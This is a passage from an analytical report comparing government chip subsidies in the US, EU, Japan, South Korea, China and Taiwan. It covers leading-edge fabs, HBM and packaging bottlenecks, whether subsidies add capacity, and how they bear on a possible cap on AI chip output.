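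The deal also removed Intel's remaining milestones. Under the new terms, all six of its projects would count as complete once the company had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, and the department found that it had already done so. The Ohio fab therefore counts as complete, although Intel does not expect to open it until 2030, so the number of "completed" CHIPS Act projects is a poor guide to how much capacity the programme has added. The government can still gain if Intel's shares rise, but it can no longer withhold payments if the fabs are not built.

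More recent awards have had little to do with AI chips. Between August 2025 and mid-July 2026, the department supported nine new projects with about $765 million in grants. The projects cover rare-earth mining and magnets, metal refining, and chips that control electric power, and none would make leading-edge logic or memory. Several of the companies gave the government shares in exchange. These awards brought the total to about $31.7 billion for 49 projects, out of $35.5 billion available.

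The Act also provided $11 billion for research, but much of that programme has stalled. The department cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion, most of it for a national research centre whose operator it concluded had been set up illegally. It also cancelled or paused projects in advanced packaging. By July 2026 it had spent only about $507 million of the research money. One of the few new awards gives $150 million to xLight, which is developing a different light source for EUV lithography. If the light source works, it could improve or replace a key part of EUV machines, which only ASML now sells.

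### Europe's 20% target

The first European Chips Act took effect in September 2023. The EU's stated reasons were much the same as those for the American law: the pandemic had exposed how far European industry depended on foreign chips, and other governments were offering subsidies. The EU wanted to roughly double its share of world chip production, measured by value, to 20% by 2030.

Under the European Act, unlike the American one, national governments provide most of the public money for factories, and the Commission decides whether their support complies with EU competition rules. To qualify, a factory generally has to be the "first of a kind" in Europe, meaning it brings in a product or process that the EU does not yet have in sufficient supply. Money from the EU's own budget goes mainly to research and helps fund five pilot lines, where companies can test new processes before moving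 them into a commercial fab.

The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, concluded in April 2025 that the EU was very unlikely to reach 20%. The Commission's own forecast at the time was 11.7% by 2030. The auditors said the EU would have to roughly quadruple its capacity to get there, because the world market was growing too. They also found that the Commission controlled only about €4.5 billion of the €86 billion the Act was expected to mobilise, so it had little power to direct the rest.

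The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the text of the planned Chips Act 2.0, puts public and private commitments to production under the first Act at more than €52 billion. But the Commission concedes that Europe's independence in chips has not yet improved materially. The proposal also states that the EU produces less than 10% of the world's semiconductors. According to a footnote, that figure counts only the revenue of companies with headquarters in the EU, so a TSMC factory in Germany would not raise it.

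The largest factory projects to go ahead under the first Act will make older kinds of chip. In August 2024 the Commission approved €5 billion of German aid for a fab in Dresden, which TSMC is building with Bosch, Infineon and NXP. The fab is designed to process 40,000 wafers a month using 12- to 28-nanometre technology, mainly for cars and industry, and should begin production in 2027. Its monthly capacity would be close to what TSMC planned for its first two Arizona fabs, but it could not make a modern AI chip.

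Europe's best chance of a new leading-edge site was Magdeburg, in eastern Germany. Intel announced two fabs there in 2022. The planned cost grew to more than €30 billion, and Germany promised just under €10 billion in aid. Intel postponed the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told employees that the company had invested too much, too soon, without adequate demand.

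Intel's Magdeburg project suggests that even a subsidy of about a third of the cost cannot make up for a lack of customers. The shortage of leading-edge chips did not help Intel much, because the companies that design AI chips wanted TSMC's processes. The European Commission draws a similar lesson from its review of the first Chips Act, warning that new European capacity could stand partly idle unless buyers pool their demand. Chipmakers would then have built more capacity than they could sell, even without a cap on AI chip output.

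### What Chips Act 2.0 proposes

The Commission published its proposal for a new Chips Act on 3 June 2026. Its two main reasons are that Europe depends too heavily on other countries to design and manufacture chips, and that it is badly prepared for a shortage. AI is much more prominent in the proposal than in the American law of 2022. The Commission notes that the EU relies almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips below 5 nanometres, including AI chips, and links the new Act to plans for large European data centres.

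The highest priority in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026) is a leading-edge fab. The plant would also join chips in advanced packages, including the side-by-side type used for AI chips. If it could buy high-bandwidth memory, it could produce finished AI chips on one site. The Commission estimates the cost at €20 billion to €40 billion in public and private money, "depending on the option chosen". Pilot production could begin between 2030 and 2033.

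News reports differ on whether the fab would use a 3-nanometre process or one below 2 nanometres. Annex II, which describes the project, gives neither figure and refers only to "leading-edge node chip manufacturing". The smaller figure may come from other parts of the annexes, where "sub-2 nm" describes an existing pilot line and "2nm and below" describes the factories that a separate chip-design project should be able to use. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) does not narrow the choice much, since its glossary counts anything at or below 7 nanometres as an "advanced node".

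The chipmaking process will probably depend on which manufacturer takes part. No European company makes leading-edge logic chips in volume, so the Commission expects to need a partner with the technology and plans to start by informally asking for expressions of interest. The choice of process matters for AI because a 3-nanometre fab that opened in the early 2030s would be several years behind TSMC.

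Some foreign companies could take part. The proposal's definition of a "domestic" company includes firms from countries that have signed the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are parties to it, but China is not. Intel, Samsung and TSMC might therefore qualify, although the rules for the largest projects generally require participants to be established in the EU.

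The annexes describe several other projects:

- **A memory factory** would cost €15 billion to €30 billion. The Commission wants it partly because demand for HBM has led manufacturers to make less ordinary memory. But the plant might make low-power memory or memory built into other chips, so it would not necessarily add to the supply of HBM.
- **A programme to design leading-edge chips**, including AI chips for data centres, would receive €8 billion to €12 billion. It would rely on other companies' fabs to make them.
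- **A programme for European AI chips and servers** would produce prototypes and test them against one another. The annexes give no budget for it.

The proposal would also keep older chips eligible for support where European industry depends on established processes, but it does not set aside separate sums for older and leading-edge chips.

To help the new factories find customers, the Commission would bring chipmakers together with carmakers, cloud companies and other large users to agree on what future chips should do. A "demand forum" would let manufacturers show their products to potential buyers, and public bodies could buy new chips jointly. Governments buying equipment for critical services could consider where its chips come from. Articles 8 to 10, which set out the main measures, do not oblige anyone to buy European chips. A €20 billion fab would probably still need large orders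 from companies that now use TSMC to fill its capacity.

The funding is even less certain. The estimates for the projects combine public and private investment without stating how much would come from each. The Commission can request EU money for the projects only under the next long-term budget, for 2028 to 2034, which governments are still negotiating. The proposal itself specifies only one operating cost, about €70 million for a platform on which companies would share information about supply.

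The Commission's internal review board rejected the impact assessment in January 2026 and asked for a clearer account of the costs and of how much independence Europe needed for each type of chip. It accepted a revised version in March, but still thought the Commission had not sufficiently analysed the risk of wasting money.

The proposal submitted in June 2026 is at the start of the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. The European Parliament and the national governments in the Council must both approve it, and either can amend it. Until a new Act takes effect, the 2023 Act remains in force.

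The table compares the American and European programmes. The American shares are calculated from the $30.7 billion in grants made by January 2025.

| Instrument | Sum | Leading-edge share | Planned capacity | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US grants | $31.7 billion awarded; $13.1 billion paid by April 2026 | About 59% logic and 20% memory | No total; about 50,000 wafers a month at TSMC's first two Arizona fabs | Projects finish between 2024 and 2033 |
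| US loans to chipmakers | $5.5 billion | About $5 billion for logic; the rest for HBM packaging | Part of the TSMC and SK hynix projects above | TSMC from 2025, SK hynix from 2028 |
| US tax credit | 35% of eligible costs | No separate figure | No total | Construction must begin before the end of 2026 |
| EU Chips Act of 2023 | More than €52 billion, public and private | Little; the largest projects make older chips | 40,000 wafers a month in Dresden | Dresden from 2027 |
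| Chips Act 2.0: logic fab | €20–40 billion, public and private (estimate) | All | None given | Pilot production in 2030–2033 |
| Chips Act 2.0: memory fab | €15–30 billion, public and private (estimate) | Not decided | None given | None given |

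## What do Japan, South Korea and China pay chipmakers to build?

The American and European programmes try to win back production that moved to Asia, where governments also subsidise chipmaking. Japan makes almost no advanced logic chips and is paying chipmakers to produce more of them there. South Korea leads the world in memory chips and wants to keep its lead. China is trying to make at home what US export controls stop it from buying.

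Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) plans to spend more than ¥10 trillion, about $63 billion, on chips and AI by the fiscal year that starts in April 2030. METI's *経済産業省における半導体政策の動向について* (2026), a briefing on its chip policy, divides this into about ¥6 trillion in grants and research contracts and at least ¥4 trillion in share purchases, loan guarantees and other finance. Some of the money is for AI data centres, so the total is not directly comparable with the American grants. The cabinet hopes the plan will lead to more than ¥50 trillion of public and private investment over ten years.

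### Rapidus

The largest recipient is Rapidus, which was founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometre logic chips on the northern island of Hokkaido with technology from IBM, and has not yet started mass production. The Japanese government had given it ¥2.6 trillion by June 2026, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026), citing the broadcaster NHK. Tech Times' *Rapidus Gets ¥150B as Japan Shifts From Chip Subsidies to Direct Ownership* (2026) cites a METI projection that the total will exceed ¥3 trillion, or $18.8 billion, by the end of fiscal 2027. That is nearly 50% more than the United States had paid out under the CHIPS Act by April 2026.

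Most of Japan's early money for Rapidus came as research contracts. Since February 2026 the government has also bought shares in the company, and in October METI disclosed plans to buy another ¥400 billion worth by fiscal 2029. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026) reports that this would bring the state's investment to ¥650 billion and is meant to help Rapidus borrow from banks. The government also intends to build factory buildings and equipment in fiscal 2027 and 2028, then hand them to Rapidus in return for more shares.

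The Japanese government has little control over Rapidus in normal times but can take much more in a crisis. METI's *第８回 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2026) lists the government's share of the votes as 11.5% after its first share purchase, because most of its shares carry no votes. If Rapidus is close to insolvency, or if its managers commit fraud, the government can convert those shares and take at least two-thirds of the votes. It also holds a "golden share", which lets it veto major decisions that would raise an economic-security concern or endanger its aims for the chip industry, currently to expand production. A later government with other aims would inherit the veto, but could use it only to block the company's decisions, not to order it to process fewer wafers.

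Rapidus opened its pilot line in April 2025 and showed a working 2-nanometre transistor three months later. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan’s government and private investors*, the company still plans to begin mass production in fiscal 2027 at 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 a month within a year. TSMC planned about twice that for its first two fabs in Arizona.

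Rapidus has made working transistors but is still far from running a profitable fab. Its president, Atsuyoshi Koike, said in early 2026 that the company was on the first of the ten stages into which Japanese climbers divide a mountain. He was in talks with more than 60 possible customers, most of them foreign companies working on AI, high-performance computing or robotics, and expected some to announce orders later in the year. Those orders will be a better test than the transistors, since Intel's plans for Magdeburg ended for lack of customers.

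Private investors have been cautious about Rapidus. METI expects the 2-nanometre project to cost a little over ¥4 trillion and the following 1.4-nanometre generation at least ¥3 trillion more. Rapidus hopes to raise about ¥1 trillion of that by selling shares to private investors, and by February 2026 it had raised ¥168 billion from 32 companies. The case for the fab rests partly on Rapidus's own forecast that the supply of 2-nanometre wafers will fall short of demand by 10–30% in 2030. METI says other analysts find a similar gap, but neither they nor Rapidus would have allowed for a limit on AI chips.

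### Kumamoto: fewer wafers, better chips

Japan's other large logic project belongs to TSMC, whose subsidiary in Kumamoto has one fab running and a second under construction. TSMC owns about 86.5% of the subsidiary, and Sony, Denso and Toyota own the rest, according to METI's *特定半導体生産施設整備等計画の概要* (2024). METI agreed to pay up to ¥476 billion towards the first fab and up to ¥732 billion towards the second.

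In 2024 the plan for TSMC's second Kumamoto fab was 48,000 wafers a month on 6- and 12-nanometre processes. In February 2026 TSMC told Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi that it would make 3-nanometre chips there instead, which are more advanced than any made in Japan today. The Japan News' *TMSC to Produce 3-Nanometer Semiconductors in Kumamoto Pref* (2026) reports that the planned investment rose from $12.2 billion to $17 billion.

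METI approved the new plan on 16 October 2026, with a first stage of 6,000 wafers a month, an eighth of the old figure, and production from December 2028. Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026) reports METI's explanation that TSMC gave up volume for performance. The final capacity will depend on how much more the government pays, and METI has asked for the money in its 2027 budget. TSMC probably intends to build more than the first stage. When Taiwan's economy ministry approved the change in March, Tseng, a reporter for the Taiwanese news site Focus Taiwan, gave the planned capacity as 15,000 wafers a month. The additional 9,000 wafers may be the part of the fab's capacity that depends most directly on a subsidy.

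TSMC also cut its plans for the first fab from 55,000 wafers a month to 45,000, and dropped the more advanced of its two process families there. The whole site will start far fewer wafers than METI expected in 2024, but it will be able to produce far more AI computing power. By the arithmetic used earlier for a fab the size of TSMC's in Arizona, 6,000 wafers a month could yield about 3 million H100-equivalents a year, if TSMC used every wafer for AI chips and secured enough memory and packaging. The first fab could not make modern AI chips.

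METI has approved up to about ¥2.16 trillion in total aid for seven fab projects, including these two. A company first asks METI to certify its plan, then applies for the money to NEDO, a government funding agency, which pays after the company reports on its performance, according to NEDO's *Specified Semiconductor Funding Program*. All seven projects must keep producing for at least ten years.

The other five make memory. Three of them, at Micron's site in Hiroshima, make DRAM, the basis of HBM. Micron can receive up to ¥713 billion for these three, including ¥500 billion for a next-generation line that should ship its first chips in mid-2028. The other two make flash memory, which stores data and matters much less for AI chips.

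METI spends smaller sums on materials and parts, and a shortage of some of these could delay AI chip production just as a shortage of wafers would. Ibiden and Shinko Electric can together receive ¥58 billion for the boards on which large chips are mounted. Nitto Boseki can receive ¥2.4 billion for a special glass cloth used in leading-edge logic packages. Grants for materials and parts, power chips and other older chip types total about ¥426 billion. With the fabs and the ¥2.6 trillion for Rapidus, the total is roughly ¥5.2 trillion, of which about 64% is for leading-edge logic and 14% for DRAM.

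### South Korea and the world's memory

South Korea has mostly helped its chipmakers by taxing them less. Tax changes known as the K-Chips Act raised the credit for large companies' spending on chip facilities from 8% to 15% in 2023, and the National Assembly raised it again to 20% in February 2025. Small companies get 30% for facilities, and research spending earns a credit of 30–50%. Like the American tax credit, these credits grow with a company's spending.

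Under a plan that President Lee Jae Myung unveiled in June 2026, Samsung, SK hynix, their suppliers and local governments are expected to invest more than $576 billion in new chip projects, according to *South Korea to launch $4.5b chip fund, speed development of semiconductor hubs*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. If all of that earned the 20% credit, the companies would save about $115 billion in tax. The real figure will be well below that, because some of the spending will not qualify and the projects will take many years. But even a fraction of it would far exceed the new public chip fund that Lee's office announced in August, which is worth 5 trillion won, or about $3.5 billion (the headline's $4.5 billion is in Singapore dollars). The fund is meant mainly for companies that supply materials, parts and equipment and for firms that design chips without making them, rather than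 for Samsung and SK hynix.

In January 2026 South Korea's National Assembly passed a special law for the chip industry by 199 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The law creates a committee under the president, a ten-year budget account, and official chip clusters where the state may pay some or all of the cost of power, water and roads, according to KBS World's *Quốc hội Hàn Quốc thông qua luật đặc biệt hỗ trợ ngành*. Legislators left out the most disputed proposal, which would have exempted the industry from the 52-hour limit on the working week, according to KBS World's *Südkorea verabschiedet Halbleiter-Sondergesetz*.

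Help with infrastructure may prove as valuable as cash, because a fab without enough power or water sits idle regardless of demand. South Korea's government plans to supply 14.7 gigawatts of electricity to the chip cluster at Yongin, south of Seoul, by 2041, and to move a military air base at Gwangju to make room for another cluster.

SK hynix and Samsung were already expanding before the June plan. SK hynix built its M15X fab in Cheongju, a project costing about 20 trillion won, mainly to make DRAM for HBM. In late 2025 Samsung restarted work on a fifth plant at Pyeongtaek, which it then expected to open in 2028. The government has not published the June plan's wafer capacity or said how much of it is for HBM.

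These memory fabs could affect the world's output of AI chips more than any logic fab now receiving a subsidy. Samsung and SK hynix make most of the world's HBM, so when memory is the main limit on production, a new memory fab in South Korea lets TSMC's customers finish more chips even if TSMC makes no more wafers. A cap on AI chips would need South Korea's cooperation almost as much as Taiwan's, and South Korea would have to limit its largest export.

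South Korea subsidizes its chipmakers, but it now also collects so much tax on their profits that the government plans to put part of the windfall into a "Future Response Fund" for national investment projects, according to CNA's *South Korea to create future fund from chip windfall to spur growth* (2026). A production limit would reduce that revenue, giving Seoul a budgetary as well as an industrial reason to resist it.

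### China's Big Fund

China's main national instrument is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. It buys stakes in companies and hopes for a return, so its size is not comparable with a sum of grants. The government has set it up in three phases:

- **2014:** about 139 billion yuan, most of it for companies that run fabs.
- **2019:** about 204 billion yuan, with more attention to equipment and materials.
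- **2024:** 344 billion yuan, or $47.5 billion. The finance ministry is the largest shareholder, and six state banks supplied about a third of the money.

The three phases total 687 billion yuan, about $95 billion at the May 2024 exchange rate. No official source breaks that total down between advanced and older chips.

Chinese provinces and cities add their own funds, land and cheap loans, often for the same projects the national government supports. In 2020, for example, the second phase of the Big Fund agreed to put $1.5 billion into the Shanghai subsidiary that runs SMIC's most advanced lines, and a Shanghai city fund agreed to add $750 million. Tax breaks go to a much wider group of chipmakers. Under rules from 2020, a fab that uses a 28-nanometre or finer process and plans to operate for more than 15 years pays no corporate income tax for ten years. The 28-nanometre process is more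 than a decade old and is used to make chips for cars and household goods, so much of this relief goes to fabs that don't make AI chips.

China also uses its subsidies and permits to build up Chinese toolmakers. At the end of 2025, news agencies citing unnamed sources reported that officials were telling chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. The government had not published such a rule, and officials reportedly relaxed it for advanced lines, where Chinese machines were not yet good enough. The equipment controls in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted rely on there being few toolmakers. Inspectors would have to monitor each additional Chinese company that learns to make a critical machine.

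### Most of China's new capacity is for older chips

SMIC, China's largest foundry, added capacity for 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 and planned to add about 40,000 more by the end of 2026, across all its processes. MForum.ru's *SMIC продолжит наращивать мощности по производству полупроводников на кремниевых пластинах* (2026), relaying Reuters, also gives the industry group SEMI's estimate that all of China's fabs could start 2.4 million wafers a month at the beginning of the year. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) cites the newspaper Nikkei's figure of under 20,000 wafers for China's output of relatively advanced chips. If that is also a monthly figure, as it seems to be, advanced chips take up less than 1% of Chinese capacity.

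"Advanced" here means performance roughly equal to that of a 7-nanometre process, or in some cases a 5-nanometre one. SMIC's 7-nanometre process would not count as leading-edge in Taiwan. The company has no EUV machines, so it prints its finest layers by repeating steps on older machines, which is slower and spoils more chips.

Nikkei's sources describe targets of 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one or two years and another 500,000 by 2030. The nearer target looks hard to reach because it requires at least 80,000 more wafers a month, twice what SMIC planned to add in 2026 across all its processes. Hua Hong, another foundry, and several companies linked to Huawei are also expanding. Feith told the Senate that dozens of fabs reportedly make restricted chips for Huawei, and that China still buys enormous amounts of chipmaking equipment from American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers. A doubling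 or tripling seems plausible on that evidence, but a fivefold rise by early 2028 would require faster construction than SMIC has announced and higher yields than any Chinese company has shown.

SMIC has no trouble selling what it makes. It ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raised its prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). In the third quarter its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion, 90.8% of it from China. The company credited AI-related demand, but the products listed in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) are power-control chips, specialised memory and controllers, which go into AI servers but are not AI chips. SMIC could still make these products under a cap on AI chips, though it might sell fewer.

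### How many AI chips does Huawei make?

Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely, partly because they count different things. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran US export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That September, the press reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. The Institute for Progress estimates Huawei's 2026 output in computing power instead of chips, at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents. If one B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, that is about 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.8% to 2% of the roughly 20 million that companies worldwide had sold by the end of 2025.

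Smuggling may have brought China more computing power than a year of Huawei's production. Feith cites an estimate that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The middle value, 660,000, is about a third of the country's total.

What holds Huawei back is less clear. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argue that a shortage of SMIC's advanced wafers is a more immediate problem for Chinese AI chips than their design. Epoch AI, as noted earlier, blames memory. A rough sum favours Epoch AI. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a column and not a strong source, gives Huawei 43% of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026. If the whole country's 20,000 wafers a month came from SMIC, Huawei would get about 103,000 wafers a year. Dividing the Institute for Progress's range by that number gives:

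62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents ÷ 103,000 wafers ≈ 0.6 to 1.6 per wafer

In the earlier example, the Arizona-sized fab made 19 large Nvidia-type chips per wafer. Huawei's slower chips explain part of the difference, since Feith puts Nvidia's best at five to eight times as powerful. The remaining gap is a factor of at least 1.5 and perhaps more than six. Low yields could explain it, and Huawei also needs some of its wafers for phone processors, but a shortage of HBM would have the same effect.

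If memory is the limit, the Big Fund could pay for five times as many advanced wafers without raising China's AI chip output nearly as much, at least until Chinese memory makers learned to produce HBM in quantity. China could use the spare logic capacity later if it obtained enough memory, including after leaving an agreement that had capped its output.

### Taiwan's tax credit

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips and subsidises new equipment at a much lower rate than its rivals. Since 2023 a company with large research spending can deduct 25% of that spending from its corporate tax, along with 5% of the cost of new equipment for advanced processes. The equipment rate is 20% in South Korea and 35% in the United States. Taiwan's two credits together can cut a company's tax bill by no more than half, and they run until the end of 2029. TSMC still keeps building at home. METI summarises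 press reports from late 2025 of three more 2-nanometre fabs in southern Taiwan, at a cost of about NT$900 billion, which might add capacity for 45,000 to 60,000 wafers a month. That is more than Rapidus plans to have after ¥3 trillion of state support. The 5% credit would cover at most NT$45 billion, or roughly $1.4 billion, of the cost of the three fabs. Taiwan's government also decides whether TSMC may invest abroad, as it did for the 3-nanometre plan in Kumamoto, so it can influence where leading-edge fabs are built outside Taiwan.

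### How the programmes answer one another

Governments often justify their own subsidies by pointing to other countries' subsidies. When South Korea passed its special law, its industry ministry described it as a response to rival countries' large subsidies and technological progress. In April 2026, METI's advisers heard that competition between national policies was becoming fiercer, especially in the United States, China and the EU. They then reviewed the latest plans of TSMC and Samsung, including a report that Samsung might raise the capacity of its fab in Taylor, Texas, from 20,000 wafers a month to more than 50,000 if it found the customers. In arguing for a new Japanese tax break on factory investment, METI compares it with recent American and German ones.

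Governments also fear losing Taiwan's supply. Fabs for chips below 10 nanometres are concentrated in Taiwan and the United States, and Takaichi told TSMC that a 3-nanometre fab in Japan was important for economic security. The American and European laws reflect the same fear. A blockade or a war would cut off most of the world's AI chips, so each government wants some production on its own soil even if the chips cost more. Because these fabs protect against a loss of supply, a government may want to keep them open even when they have little to make.

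TSMC gives a simpler reason for changing its plan in Kumamoto. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told Takaichi that the company was responding to demand for AI. Both explanations can be true, since demand made a 3-nanometre fab worth building somewhere and Japan's money may have helped decide where. But if demand matters more, ending the subsidy race would slow the growth in AI chips less than the size of the budgets suggests.

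It is harder to tell whether US export controls have increased Chinese spending. Critics often say the controls push China to build its own industry. Feith, who wants tighter controls, replies that Beijing sought self-reliance long before them, and that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable controls on those products. The timing of the Big Fund gives some support to both views. Its first phase came five years before the United States restricted sales to Huawei, but the second followed those restrictions by a few months, and the third and largest came in the second year after Washington cut off advanced chips and the tools to make them.

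The controls have had a more visible effect on who buys Chinese chips. Companies that cannot get Nvidia's best products have to compete for SMIC's wafers, which helps SMIC fill its fabs and raise its prices. The United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025, but none had arrived by the following April. Feith suspects that some officials in Beijing wanted to make Chinese AI companies rely on Huawei. Ma's article in the state-run *Global Times* quotes observers who call the switch to domestic chips irreversible whatever Washington does. The newspaper has an interest in saying so, but if the observers are right, relaxing the controls as part of a deal on AI would not remove China's reason to keep building.

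American legislators are now copying part of the Chinese approach. The proposed Chip EQUIP Act would stop subsidised American fabs from relying on equipment from "foreign entities of concern", a category aimed mainly at China. Both countries would then subsidise fabs on the condition that they avoid the other's toolmakers. Over time, treaty inspectors would have to cover two separate supply chains, whereas the 2025 draft could largely rely on one.

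The table leaves out private investment. Capacities are wafers a month, and "none given" means that the programme itself has no published figure.

| Instrument | Sum | Leading-edge share | Planned capacity | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: Rapidus | ¥2.6 trillion by June 2026; more than ¥3 trillion projected | All (2 nm) | 6,000, then about 25,000 | Production from fiscal 2027 |
| Japan: TSMC's first Kumamoto fab | Up to ¥476 billion | None | 45,000 | Shipping since December 2024 |
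| Japan: TSMC's second Kumamoto fab | Up to ¥732 billion under the old plan; new sum undecided | All (3 nm) | 6,000 in the first stage | December 2028 |
| Japan: Micron's DRAM in Hiroshima | Up to ¥713 billion | All, counting each new generation of DRAM | 40,000 for each of three projects | 2023 to 2028 |
| South Korea: K-Chips Act | Credit of 20% for large companies, 30% for small ones | No separate figure | None given | Current rates passed in February 2025 |
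| South Korea: chip fund | 5 trillion won | Little direct; for suppliers and chip designers | None given | Announced in August 2026 |
| China: Big Fund | 687 billion yuan in three phases | No published split | None given; chipmakers reportedly aim for 100,000 advanced wafers | 2014, 2019 and 2024 |
| Taiwan: tax credit | 25% of research and 5% of advanced equipment | Most of the equipment credit | None given | 2023 to 2029 |

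## How much AI chip capacity do subsidies add, and is it more than a cap would allow?

When a government pays for part of a fab, the world may gain capacity, or a company may build in one country what it would otherwise have built in another. Additionality is the share of subsidised capacity that nobody would have built anywhere without the subsidy. It is probably low for most of the American grants and high for Rapidus, Japan's state-backed chipmaker. But whether additionality is low or high, a cap on AI chip output could leave much of the industry idle. By the end of 2026, companies will probably be making AI chips at two and a half to five times the rate needed to replace old ones.

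### How much of the cost do governments cover?

Direct grants cover a small part of most American projects. Samsung's grant covers 12.8% of the $37 billion it planned to invest in Texas, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is a larger share than TSMC, Intel or Micron received, even though the Commerce Department had cut Samsung's award by 26% from the preliminary figure. TrendForce's *CHIPS Act Funding Highlights before Trump Takes Office* (2024) reports that the department cited market conditions and the scale of Samsung's investment.

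| Project | Direct public support | Planned investment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona, when it won the award | $6.6 billion grant | $65 billion | 10% |
| TSMC, Arizona, since March 2025 | The same grant | $165 billion | 4% |
| SK hynix, Indiana | $458 million grant | $3.87 billion | 12% |
| Samsung, Texas | $4.7 billion grant | $37 billion | 12.8% |
| Intel, Magdeburg (cancelled) | Just under €10 billion | More than €30 billion | About a third |
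| Rapidus, first two chip generations | More than ¥3 trillion (projected) | About ¥7 trillion | More than 40% |

The American percentages leave out loans and the investment tax credit. If all of Samsung's spending qualified for the credit at 35%, the credit and the grant together would cover nearly half of the project's cost. The credit is therefore more likely than the grants to have changed what companies built.

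### Did the money change what companies built?

Some companies did wait for subsidies. GlobalFoundries committed to a second fab in Malta, New York, in July 2021. Six months later, local media reported that it was holding back its construction plans until Congress passed the CHIPS Act. In January 2024, TSMC cited uncertainty about its award as one reason for delaying its second fab in Arizona.

The Congressional Research Service also summarises a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which found that chip companies in the United States began hiring in anticipation of subsidies as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier bill. That was more than a year before the CHIPS Act became law in August 2022, so simply comparing the industry before and after the Act would understate the subsidies' effect. But we can't tell from US hiring whether the same companies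 would otherwise have expanded in Taiwan or South Korea.

TSMC's later decisions suggest that the grant mattered less than demand. The company added $100 billion to its Arizona plans without receiving a larger grant. The tax credit, which grows with spending, may have helped, and so may the threat of tariffs. TSMC also planned three more fabs in Taiwan, where the equipment credit is only 5%, so its American fabs have not simply replaced Taiwanese ones.

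Memory makers may need even less help from governments. According to Epoch AI, large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix and the EUV machines to equip them. A subsidy for one of those lines would probably replace private money.

Rapidus's planned 25,000 wafers a month, by contrast, are largely additional, unless TSMC builds less because Rapidus has taken some of its customers. The Japanese government has supplied more than nine-tenths of what Rapidus has raised from the state and private shareholders, and private investors have shown little sign that they would build the fab alone. SMIC is an intermediate case, since it would probably have expanded without the Big Fund, though more slowly, because its fabs are full and it can raise prices.

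### When does a 35% credit create a fab?

In an invented example, a leading-edge fab costs $20 billion to build in Arizona and $15 billion in Taiwan, and running costs are the same in both places. The American credit cuts the cost in Arizona to $13 billion, while Taiwan's 5% credit cuts the cost there to $14.25 billion. The company's decision depends on the fab's value, which is what all its future earnings, after running costs, are worth today.

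| Value of the fab | Without the American credit | With the American credit | Effect on world capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22 billion | Company builds in Taiwan | Company builds in Arizona | None |
| $13.5 billion | Company does not build | Company builds in Arizona | One more fab |
| $11 billion | Company does not build | Company does not build | None |

In this example, the credit adds a fab only if the fab is worth between $13 billion and $14.25 billion. If it is worth more, the company would have built it in Taiwan anyway, and the credit changes only the location. During a boom, companies expect most new leading-edge fabs to be worth well over their cost, so the credit is more likely to move a fab than to add one.

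By the same arithmetic, an American site is cheaper than a Taiwanese one after tax credits if it costs less than 46% more before them (0.95 ÷ 0.65 = 1.46). At the old 25% credit rate, the limit was 27%. Compared with South Korea, which offers large companies a 20% credit, the limit at the current 35% rate is 23%.

The example assumes that the company can build as much as it likes in Taiwan. If it were short of land, power or engineers there, a fab in Arizona would add to world capacity. But labour is scarce in the United States too. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' lobby group, has projected that 67,000 of the new jobs in American chip manufacturing and design, or 58%, will go unfilled by 2030.

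Competing subsidies add more capacity together than each does alone. If Taiwan matched the 35% credit, its fab would cost $9.75 billion and the company would build there again. The company would also build any fab worth more than $9.75 billion, whereas with no credits in either place a fab would have to be worth at least $15 billion. Each government could conclude that its own programme mostly moves fabs around, even though the programmes together increased the world's capacity.

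### What limits AI chip output in 2026?

A new fab adds AI chips straight away only if it supplies whatever is scarcest. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) finds all three main inputs oversubscribed:

- **Leading-edge wafers:** C.C. Wei of TSMC said in November 2025 that demand for 3-nanometre wafers was three times capacity, and that he had considered wearing a T-shirt reading "no more wafers". Some customers have reportedly offered double the usual price.
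- **HBM:** Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of customers' demand for memory.
- **Packaging:** Nvidia alone has booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2026, more than half of the projected total.

HBM is probably the tightest of these, and the makers' expansion plans are consistent with Epoch AI's forecast of a shortage through 2027. Samsung plans to expand its HBM capacity by nearly half by the end of 2026, but mostly for next-generation HBM. SK hynix's and Micron's new fabs will not reach mass production before 2027.

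techsoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* reports TrendForce's projection that the packaging shortfall will narrow from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year, as TSMC expands towards 120,000–140,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI uses a lower figure for the same date, 90,000–110,000.

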